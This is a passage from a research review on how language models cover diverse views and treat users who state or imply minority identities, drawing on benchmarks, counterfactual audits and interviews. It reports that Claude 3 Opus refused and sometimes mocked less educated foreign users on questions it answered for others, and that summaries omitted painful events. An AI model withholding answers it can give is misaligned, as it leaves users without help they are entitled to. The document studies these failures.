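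The models' ranking depends heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the questions about values, DeepSeek V3 came first (0.492) and o4-mini second to last (0.395). In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini did best overall. In the full version, Gemma 3 27B's unweighted score was clearly below the average, and no other model's score differed clearly from it.

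### Coverage and political neutrality

A politically neutral answer does not necessarily cover many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with Model Slant, a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which people compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned. Seven models and 15 questions appear in both studies. People tended to judge models with higher coverage as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. All seven leaned towards the Democrats.

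Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a vague centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting most views, and that an answer with several distinct views can seem biased by comparison. The carbon example suggests a less favorable explanation. The answer from o4-mini took a side and satisfied 49 of the 60 people because they agreed with it, while Llama 4 Maverick's answer avoided taking a side and satisfied three. If most participants agree with a one-sided answer, it can match a balanced one on coverage and do much better on weighted coverage.

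Poole-Dayan and colleagues raise the possibility of a trade-off between neutrality and coverage, but with only seven models, the correlation is very weak evidence for one. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 36 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The individual answers do show that neutrality and coverage are different properties and that a developer who measures only neutrality may miss large gaps in coverage.

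### Scores for newer models

The human ratings cover only the original eight models, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues list no others on the project's web page. To score newer models without recruiting more people, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would have rated a new answer. They gave it the participant's written opinion and ratings of other answers to the same question.

Measured this way, coverage on the 15 political questions was 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest of any model, so newer models do not consistently do better. Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 scored close to o4-mini, which still ranked first.

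These scores are less reliable than they look. Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Predicting that each participant would rate a new answer at their average for the other seven was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70 points.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between automated and human scores. But they calculated it by replacing one model's ratings at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven, so each comparison was mostly of human scores with themselves. When all eight models are ranked by their published predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

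Models also have trouble with the simpler task of counting the views in a text. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests this with arguments from the debate site Kialo, rewritten in the style of Reddit discussions. Leading models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread passages where a writer concedes a point to the other side. A model that makes these mistakes when judging an answer could credit the answer with a view that it mentions only to dismiss.

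### Views that nobody holds

An answer could achieve high coverage by listing every position imaginable, including some that no one takes. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore argue that a claim of coverage also needs evidence that people actually support the views in the answer. Coverage and this second property, validity, have the same numerator:

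coverage = views that people hold and the answer includes / views that people hold

validity = views that people hold and the answer includes / views that the answer includes

If people hold four views on a question and an answer presents five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. An answer that lists twenty positions, including all four, has full coverage but a validity of 4/20. OvertonBench does not measure validity, because participants judge only whether their own view is present, so an invented view does not lower the model's score.

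Validity is harder to measure than coverage, especially for minority views. A view held by 1 percent of a population will be missing from a random sample of 60 people about 55 percent of the time. If researchers take their list of real views from that sample, they will usually mark down an answer that includes the rare view because they will count the view as invented.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use both formulas and call them by their usual names, recall and precision. Their test, PluralEval, takes its list of human views from about 1,200 Reddit threads in three forums on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. Software splits the comments into single claims and groups those that make the same point. The tested model then lists a set number of opinions on the topic, such as ten, in one response,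 and another language model checks which of them match the groups.

Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, because the models then tended to leave out opposing views. The user's belief also affected the models' judgement of what other people think. In a check on the forum for moral disputes, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two opinions 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent of the time with one that stated a belief. A user who wants to know how others see a quarrel may therefore get a narrower and less accurate picture after telling the model their own side.

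PluralEval explicitly prompts models for a range of opinions, so it does not quite test their default answers. A model that lists ten views on request could still give only one when someone just asks a question. Mundada and colleagues leave ordinary single answers to future work.

The automated matching is also imperfect. On 100 pairs of opinions, half of which the language model had judged to match, the model agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most of its errors came from treating related but different opinions as the same. Such errors would tend to inflate both coverage and validity, and they matter most for a minority view that differs subtly from a popular one. A peer reviewer objected that Mundada and colleagues had not shown that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. They replied that a rater would have to know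 all the views on a topic to judge this. In OvertonBench, people answer only about their own view, which avoids that difficulty.

Another reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. A view that is common elsewhere but rare on Reddit may not be on the list, so a model would not lose coverage for omitting it and could lose validity for including it.

Neither benchmark shows whether answers cover some social groups' views less well than others'. In OvertonBench, a minority is a set of people who voted differently from most participants, whatever their race, age or religion. Wu and Bodhwani found four works that met their criteria for measuring coverage against a general population, but none that did so by country or by subgroup. A study could do this by including enough Muslim or disabled participants to identify the different views within each group, then counting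 how many of those views an answer covers.

### Coverage over many answers

Coverage can also describe a collection of texts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares Goodreads book reviews with reviews written by models. It examines what the reviews discuss, because two equally positive reviews can praise different things, such as the plot, the prose or the research.

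The researchers took 100 books in five genres, with 1,500 human reviews of each. They used software to group sentences with similar meanings, so each group roughly corresponds to one thing reviewers talk about. They built the groups from 1,000 reviews of each book and kept the other 500 for comparison. They then had small versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and three open models, write 100 reviews of each book. In some cases they just requested a review, in some they raised the temperature setting, and in some they asked the model to write as an invented person.

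Some combinations of model and prompt came close to covering the full range of what people discuss, but rarer perspectives still appeared much less often than in human reviews. Coverage therefore looks good even though distributional pluralism is poor. If a topic appears in 5 percent of human reviews and in one of a model's 100 reviews, the model has covered it, but someone who reads a single generated review will hardly ever see it. OvertonBench rates individual answers, so it better reflects what a reader gets.

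Coverage can matter for facts as well as opinions. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database that can record several competing values for the same fact. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged that a claim was disputed. Letting a model reason before it answered hurt more often than it helped.

### Summaries of public opinion

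For an open question, researchers have to find out which views an answer should include. A summary is easier to check because researchers can compare it with the source text. Anything in the source but missing from the summary has definitely been omitted, though not necessarily erased.

Governments and other organisations could use such summaries to condense thousands of public comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on its informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymaking. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given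 opinion would rate a summary.

To study minority opinions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new responses on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who answered yes as the minority. Eighteen models then summarised each set of 1,000 responses, and DeliberationJudge scored how well each summary represented each response, from 0 to 1.

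Minority opinions scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The judge's scale spans eight points of the original ratings because it also had to cover comparisons between summaries. On the five-point scale that people used, the largest tariff gap is therefore about 0.64 points, which is substantial, and the AI gap is about 0.16 points, which is small.

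People can be wrong about whether others agree with them, so the researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions. Within each stance on tariffs, or each theme in the responses about AI, it picked out the 10% of responses least similar to their neighbours. For example, one person thought that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another used AI for advice on fermenting kombucha. The unusual responses scored lower than the rest by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers divided the responses at random into groups of the same sizes, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so unequal group sizes don't explain the gaps.

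The two methods identified mostly different people. On each topic, fewer than 10 percent of the people in either minority were in both. Many people who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often with uncertainty. One, for example, was unsure whether tariffs would do good or harm and wanted more data.

The random division cannot rule out that DeliberationJudge may simply give lower scores to hesitant or unusual responses, however well a summary represents them. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is much better than the general-purpose models the researchers tested but leaves plenty of room for such a bias. Its ranking of the five original models on representativeness also matched people's ranking only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.60. A better test would ask the people who wrote the minority opinions to rate how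 well the summaries represented them.

A lower score for minority opinions is also not necessarily a fault. A summary of 1,000 responses has to leave out most of what people wrote, and a reader who wants to know what the public thinks may reasonably want more space for common opinions. The summary is at fault when it gives no sign that an opinion exists, but an average score does not show whether this has happened. Longer inputs may not help either, since overall scores rose until the models received about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

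### Summaries of life stories

Summarizing one person's account of their own life doesn't require weighing competing opinions. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews from a long-running study of American adults. Interviewees had described their lives as chapters of a book, in passages averaging about 3,500 words. About 57 percent of the participants were White and 43 percent Black, and nearly two thirds were women.

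The interviews are private, so Subbiah and colleagues could use only models that run on their own computers. They chose three small ones, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and had each write five summaries of every interview. The basic prompt did not mention race or gender, although a model could often infer them from the story.

Some of the distortions were serious. One man described doing well at school before family circumstances contributed to an addiction, but a summary stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction. Another summary gave the impression that a Black interviewee who had grown up with few positive experiences of White people hated them. The summaries included both interviewees, but they might not recognise themselves in them.

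To look for broader patterns, the researchers compared the wording and meaning of the summaries with those of the interviews. The summaries kept about the same share of each of the four groups' own words. With the smaller Llama model, White men's summaries were closer in meaning to the interviews than Black men's and women's were. With the larger Llama, they were closer than White women's. With Qwen, Black men's summaries were the furthest in meaning from the interviews. Part of these gaps could come from the measurement, because it relies on a language model that may process some ways of speaking more accurately than others.

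Compared with the interviews, the summaries also made White men seem more competent and their stories more positive, and made Black men seem warmer, which fits familiar stereotypes. When the researchers added the interviewee's race and gender to the prompt, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among Black men's values. Each interviewee's story was the same with and without the label, so this change must come from the models.

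Three psychology students who knew the interviews well then read eight of them in full, two from each group, and evaluated the summaries. They rated accuracy from 1 to 4 and noted any racial or gender stereotypes. Two or three students assessed each interview.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black interviewees | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| Accuracy, White interviewees | 3.33 | 2.54 | 2.71 |
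| Accuracy, women | 3.54 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Accuracy, men | 2.71 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Racial stereotypes, Black interviewees | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Racial stereotypes, White interviewees | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender stereotypes, women | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Gender stereotypes, men | 33% | 25% | 33% |

All three models summarised women's stories more accurately than men's, and the students found more gender stereotypes in the men's summaries. This contradicts the usual expectation that women fare worse. One model was more accurate for White interviewees, another was more accurate for Black interviewees, and the third showed no difference by race. The students found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees' stories.

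With only four men and four women, one unusually complicated life could account for much of a difference between the sexes. The students also gave the same rating only 58 percent of the time. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that larger models may not solve these problems, since the smallest model produced the fewest stereotypes. But three models from two families are too few to show a trend. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the measured shifts are small and that some models may be good enough for practical use.

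The students' most consistent complaint was that the models left out or glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview repeatedly omitted a brother's death, and another mentioned the murder of the interviewee's father only in passing. One woman had spoken at length about being sexually abused as a child, and the summaries did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues think safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject.

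## What changes when the user states an identity

Users can sometimes correct a default answer that doesn't fit them by saying who they are. Researchers test the effect of such statements with a method they call a counterfactual audit. They send a model two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as the sentence "I'm Black", and compare the answers. If the answers differ consistently, the added detail must be the cause.

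Interpreting the difference between the two answers is harder than detecting it. Suppose a model mentions that a Lyme rash can look like a bruise only after the user writes "I have dark brown skin". The new sentence is true and relevant, so its absence from the first answer shows that the default answer described light skin. Now suppose a user describes feeling lonely, adds "I'm an immigrant", and gets a reply about how isolating immigration can be, though the user never gave that as the reason. That reply shows what the model associates with immigrants but reveals little about the default. An audit detects both changes in the same way, so a person has to judge whether the identity is relevant to the question.

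One useful control is to state a majority identity, such as "I'm White", which shows whether the model reacts to every identity or only to some. Another is to state a neutral fact, such as "I'm a teacher", which shows how much an answer changes when the user gives any personal detail.

### The same post with sixteen openings

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, used both controls to study replies to people in distress. They took 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts from a Reddit support forum, 153 posts from the same forum that were about loneliness but did not mention suicide, and 500 posts about self-harm from a second collection. They left out posts that mentioned the writer's sexual orientation, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

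Each post then got sixteen versions. Nine opened with a minority identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four with a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two opened with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", and one had nothing added. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, producing about 250,000 responses. The results below come from the simpler set, which asked for a kind and helpful reply.

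The user's stated identity made little difference to how safely the models responded, although the models differed greatly from one another. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk of suicide in about half of its responses and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 96 percent. Within each model, the rates of recognising this risk and of giving details of crisis services each differed by less than 2 percentage points between minority and majority identities. Refusals and scores on a 29-item checklist of risky replies were also similar, with small exceptions.

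The explanations for the distress did change. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each response presumed or suggested that the writer's identity was a cause. The table gives the percentage of responses that did so for the posts about suicidal thoughts.

| Stated identity | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5 9B | MedGemma 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 14.4 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
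| Trans | 6.9 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Black | 5.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gay | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Latino | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Disabled | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lesbian | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bisexual | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Muslim | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the four majority identities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
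| Average of student and teacher | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Most responses did not blame the writer's identity, even those from the two models that did so most often. The rates were higher on posts about self-harm, where Gemini linked the distress to being an immigrant in 34 percent of responses and Qwen in 20 percent. They were also higher on posts about loneliness, where the rate for immigrants averaged 14.3 percent across all six models, compared with 5.1 percent on posts about suicidal thoughts.

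The last row of the table, which covers posts with no stated identity, is a check on the others. The judge still flagged Gemini's answers to about 11 of these 654 posts, so either the judge made mistakes or the models inferred an identity from the post. Small rates in the other rows are therefore weak evidence that stating an identity changed the answers. Gemini's rates for bisexual and Muslim writers are about the same as or lower than its rate for posts with no stated identity, and Llama's and Phi's rates are barely higher than their own rates for those posts. The strong evidence comes from Gemini and Qwen, and mainly concerns immigrants, trans people, Black people and gay people.

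One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions. They agreed with 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged and found none in the 25 responses it had passed. This suggests that flagged responses usually contain an attribution, but it is a weak test of how many the judge missed. If 5 percent of the unflagged responses blamed the identity, a sample of 25 would still contain none of them about 28 percent of the time.

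Some of the paired replies are nearly identical except for the cause they give. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. The reply included "financial worries" when the message contained "I'm White", but the same sentence had "your immigration status" instead when the message contained "I'm an immigrant". Another writer feared a husband's reaction to a suicidal crisis. That reply referred to shame about emotions when the message contained "I'm straight" and to shame about bisexuality when it contained "I'm bisexual".

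People who open a post with "I'm an immigrant" presumably think it matters, but the same is true of people who open with "I'm a teacher", and the models almost never blamed the job, though teaching can be stressful too. A better defence of the models is that discrimination harms the mental health of many minority groups. Goel and colleagues accept this but reply that a pattern across a population does not establish why one person is unhappy. Their test shows that the post did not support the explanation. The explanation could still be true, and some writers might feel understood when a reply raises it, but nobody asked the writers about either possibility.

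The researchers call the pattern "compassionate othering", a term from a study of how medical students wrote about refugee patients. The students expressed concern but saw the patients mainly in terms of the hardship they assumed refugees had suffered.

The second set of instructions, which the team wrote with a clinician, almost removed the problem, cutting the rate for minority identities to 0.3 percent on the Reddit posts and 0.8 percent on the self-harm posts. In a crisis, these instructions required a reply of under about 150 words that urged the writer to get help and gave no other advice, which left little room to explain anyone's distress. Useful references to identity also became rarer, so the instructions didn't make the models better at handling identity.

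### Gay and straight users of ChatGPT

A smaller audit found a similar pattern with human judges. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that people had sent to therapists on the site Counsel Chat. They made three versions of each question: one unchanged, one in which the user was straight, and one in which the user was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. In March 2026 they gave each version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times.

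| Behaviour in at least one of the three answers | No identity | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the identity | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Focuses on it unnecessarily | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Treats the user unfairly because of it | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leaves the question partly unanswered | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

ChatGPT never refused, and its practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions. For LGBTQIA+ users, it mostly added explanation. It told a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh that many gay men use humour "as a social shield". Another, depressed because of chronic pain, got the advice "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man." A straight user who asked about the winter blues was told that being straight made no difference to the advice.

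A question counted if even one of its three answers showed the behaviour, which makes the behaviour look more common than it was. The nine questions with unnecessary focus represent between 9 and 27 of the 150 answers, or 6 to 18 percent. The gap between nine and zero is still unlikely to be chance. But the study is poor evidence that ChatGPT treats LGBTQIA+ users unfairly in the stronger sense, because the gap there, between two and zero, could be chance.

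ChatGPT reassured one woman about being bisexual, though she had not mentioned her sexuality. She had asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication could be causing them. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an invented identity, but it could also have come from other prompts, since the ChatGPT app can remember details between chats. The researchers opened a new chat each time, but they kept the default settings and do not mention turning memory off. If it was on, some of the answers may reflect earlier chats as well as the prompt.

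### Queer characters in everyday settings

The same narrowing appears when the person is a fictional character. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families act out ordinary conversations, such as a tenant meeting a landlord or an employee discussing poor performance with a supervisor. One character in each conversation had one of 20 queer identities, such as "trans man", or one of 12 others, such as "man" or "straight man". The model played either this character or the person talking to them.

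The simplest measure counts forms of the words "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair". These were about 5 to 31 times as frequent in the conversations with queer characters, depending on the model. A landlord meeting "a man" asked about parking and the length of the lease, while a landlord meeting "a trans man" began by assuring him of respect for diversity.

For a second measure, a small Llama model answered yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether the text focused more on the character's gender or sexuality than on the setting. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.3 70B's texts that received a yes to that question.

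| Setting | Model speaks to a queer character | Model speaks to another character | Model plays a queer character | Model plays another character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 0.2 |
| Doctor's appointment | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 1.3 |
| Work | 10.2 | 0.1 | 62.4 | 1.8 |
| Letter of recommendation | 27.4 | 14.0 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| Everyday chat | 34.0 | 16.4 | 79.4 | 36.8 |

The effect is much stronger when the model plays the character, as in fiction or a simulated survey. An assistant usually speaks to a person instead, so the first two columns are the better guide to ordinary use.

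The individual percentages are doubtful because the judge's labels were inconsistent. When Llama 3.1 70B played landlords speaking to queer tenants, the judge labeled 28 percent of the texts as referring to or implying the tenant's gender or sexuality, but 40 percent as focusing on it more than on the setting. The second figure should not be higher, because a text that focuses on the tenant's gender or sexuality must also refer to or imply it. The word counts, which don't depend on the judge, show the same overall pattern.

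A third measure compares whole ranges of topics. The same small model listed ten topics for each text, 50 times over, which gives every topic a share of the total. If P and Q are the shares for queer and other characters, and M is the average of the two, then:

topic divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is computed from KL, the divergence used in preference training, and 0 again means no difference. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across the models and settings. To test whether chance could explain the differences, Ghosal and colleagues randomly shuffled the texts between the groups. Most of the real differences were larger than shuffling would produce.

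When asked about holidays, family and work, Llama's queer characters brought up acceptance, coming out and pronouns, while the others brought up Christmas, siblings and traditions. Gemma's queer patients talked to their doctors about transition and hormone therapy, while its other patients talked about symptoms. Trans patients use the term "trans broken arm syndrome" for the real version of this, in which a clinician asks about gender when the patient has come about something unrelated.

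It may be realistic for queer characters to mention discrimination more often, because queer people face more of it. Ghosal and colleagues answer that queer people have routine conversations too, and that rarely showing these in stories limits how others imagine their lives. One weakness of the study's design is that the comparison group mixes plain labels such as "man" with explicit ones such as "cisgender man", and the results do not separate them. Some of the difference may therefore come from naming any sexuality or gender identity, which can make a model treat it as important.

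### When the identity is only implied

Users often reveal who they are without saying so. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether this changes a model's answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same question to the end of each. The questions asked for medical, legal or salary advice, eligibility for government benefits, or politically charged facts. All could be answered with yes, no or a number, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

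Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered differently depending on the identity the user stated. For the same symptoms, they were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor to users from most non-White groups than to White users, and less likely to recommend it to older users than to younger ones. They were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit. On political facts such as the effect of climate change on extreme weather, both models leaned towards answers that conservatives favour when the user was older or Black, and towards answers that liberals favour when the user was Hispanic or female. On some subjects, the user's race or gender made a statistically significant difference to the answers to more than half of the questions.

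But with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also chose the ones each model was least certain about, where a small influence is most likely to show.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, measured the size of these effects. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. In the other subjects, the largest significant gap was about 5 percentage points. Recommended salaries varied far more, by up to $20,000, depending on which individual conversation came before the recommendation.

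The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Discussing luxury travel raised it, and discussing budgeting or a job search lowered it. With Gemma 3, the recommended salaries of two users who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they did not. For users who had discussed different topics, the average differences were $1,678 and $1,681. Belonging to a different group therefore added only $14 or $3 to the average difference, while discussing a different topic added more than $170.

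The models also seemed bad at working out who was writing. Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, tried to infer seven of the writer's traits from a conversation. It did better on only two of them, gender and fluency in English, than it would have by always guessing the most common group.

Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest that conversation topic partly stands in for demographic group, because groups tend to discuss different things. For instance, younger users ask about job searches more often, so the assistant suggests slightly lower salaries to them. But accounting for topic reduced the estimated influence of demographic traits by only about 14 percent, leaving most of that small influence unexplained. Kearney and colleagues found lower suggested salaries for older users instead, so the direction of the age effect is also unsettled.

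Different ways of revealing the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million advice questions to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also translated questions into African American English. For each cue, they measured how much the answer to each question differed from the answer given without any cue.

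When the cue was the same, the shifts in answers for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the cue differed, the correlation was about 0.66. How users revealed their race therefore affected the answers more than which race it was. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

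Tonneau and colleagues give two reasons. Some cues barely indicate which group the user belongs to, and others change more than the identity, as dialect changes the wording of the whole question. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues in seven models. They also warn against relying on a single cue, especially a very explicit one that real users seldom give. This warning applies to the audits of distress, which stated the user's identity in a blunt opening sentence. Someone who instead mentions a visa application halfway through a post might get a different reply.

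### Users described as uneducated

A stated background can also make answers less accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) added short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions. The models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, date from 2024, so the results show what can happen rather than how current assistants behave. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly.

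| User in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, from the US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated, from Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, from the US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, from Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by less than 1 point for the highly educated one, so nationality and low education together lowered accuracy far more than nationality alone. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies, though it fell two or three points with another set. Llama did badly with any of these biographies, including the educated American's, which looks more like distraction than prejudice. In a separate comparison, all three models also did worse on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described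 a non-native English speaker.

Claude also refused to answer about 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4 percent when the prompt included no biography. It sometimes wrote that it could not answer confidently given the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

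Some of that mockery imitated broken English or rural American speech. Claude may have treated the biography as a character to play, since the prompt did not specify whose it was. The biographies were also crude, and GPT-4 wrote some of them when asked for a person who was "very uneducated" and spoke poor English. Their wording affected the results too. Claude's score rose from 69 to about 80 percent with a different pair of biographies of less educated Iranians. These results are better evidence that a model can withhold answers it is able to give than of how often real users with little schooling get worse answers.

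### Two opposite failures

An answer can fail a minority user by ignoring a circumstance that matters, as when a description of a rash fits only light skin. It can also make the opposite mistake and reduce the user to that circumstance, as when a reply to a grieving person attributes their grief to their race. When researchers told tuned models to rate comments as women would, the models exaggerated how easily women take offence, which is another form of the second mistake.

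A stated identity should change an answer only when it bears on the question, and the same identity can be essential to one question and irrelevant to another. An assistant should describe a rash differently to a user who says "I'm Black" than to one who says "I'm White", but it should not give them different explanations of why a friend's death hurts. Whether an assistant treats users equally therefore doesn't show whether its answers are good.

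A model can ignore an identity that matters to the question or bring up one that doesn't, and telling it to mention identity more cannot fix both failures. Suppose 100 users each state an identity and ask a question, and the identity matters to 20 of the questions. If the model ignores it in 10 of those 20 and brings it up needlessly in 4 of the other 80, it gives 14 poor answers. Suppose that after being told to mention identity more, the model ignores it in only 2 of the 20 but brings it up needlessly in 24 of the 80. It now gives 26 poor answers. Hiding the identity from the model would prevent needless mentions, but the model would then fail to consider identity in all 20 cases where it matters. Neither change makes the model better at recognizing when identity matters.

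Tests that measure only one failure can reward the other. A model that ignored identity entirely would score perfectly on a count of unsupported explanations, and the reply about the gay man's humour would get full marks on a count of how often answers mention a minority. In the audit by Goel and colleagues, 16.9 percent of responses to minority writers with suicidal thoughts referred to the identity. More than half of these references, 9.8 percent of all responses, offered a specialised service such as a helpline for LGBTQ+ people, and 1.9 percent blamed the identity for the distress. A count of mentions would score both kinds of reference the same.

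The same group can also experience both failures. Of the nine minorities, immigrants were the most likely to have their distress blamed on their identity, yet fewer than 1 percent of the replies to their posts about suicidal thoughts offered a service for immigrants. Both failures can also occur in a single phrase. When the reply said "your immigration status" instead of "financial worries", it brought up a problem the writer had not raised and left out the rent, which the writer had mentioned.

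## What users report and what tests of public chatbots find

Interviews can show what gay or non-binary readers make of a chatbot's writing, which researchers can't learn by testing whether an answer changes when the user mentions being gay, or by counting the non-binary characters in a thousand stories. Interviews also bring up problems that nobody had thought to measure.

### Non-binary readers and ChatGPT's stories

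Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people with an average age of about 26, of whom nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. In interviews of about an hour, the participants read stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in February 2024 about someone buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or having unspecified "experiences". For each topic, the researchers had asked ChatGPT ten times for a story about each of "a person", "a man", "a woman" and "a non-binary person".

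When asked for stories about "a person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of the 40 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. When asked for stories about a non-binary person, it often centered the plot on the character's gender. For example, being misgendered came up as a difficulty 13 times.

Some non-binary and transgender participants objected to both patterns. One noticed that the model never seemed to write a transgender character unless asked. Another called a story about a non-binary job applicant "so cis-centric", meaning that it treated people who identify with their gender assigned at birth as the norm. The same participant complained that the story reduced the applicant's identity "to a struggle", although a simple count of non-binary characters would have recorded the applicant as a successful inclusion.

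Leaving gender out of the request didn't satisfy everyone either. Some non-binary participants liked the stories about "a person" because they made fewer assumptions, but three were offended by their lack of diversity. Women also criticised the stories about non-binary characters, and one said the characters were "just non-binary, not a mythical creature". Two of the men saw nothing wrong with those stories.

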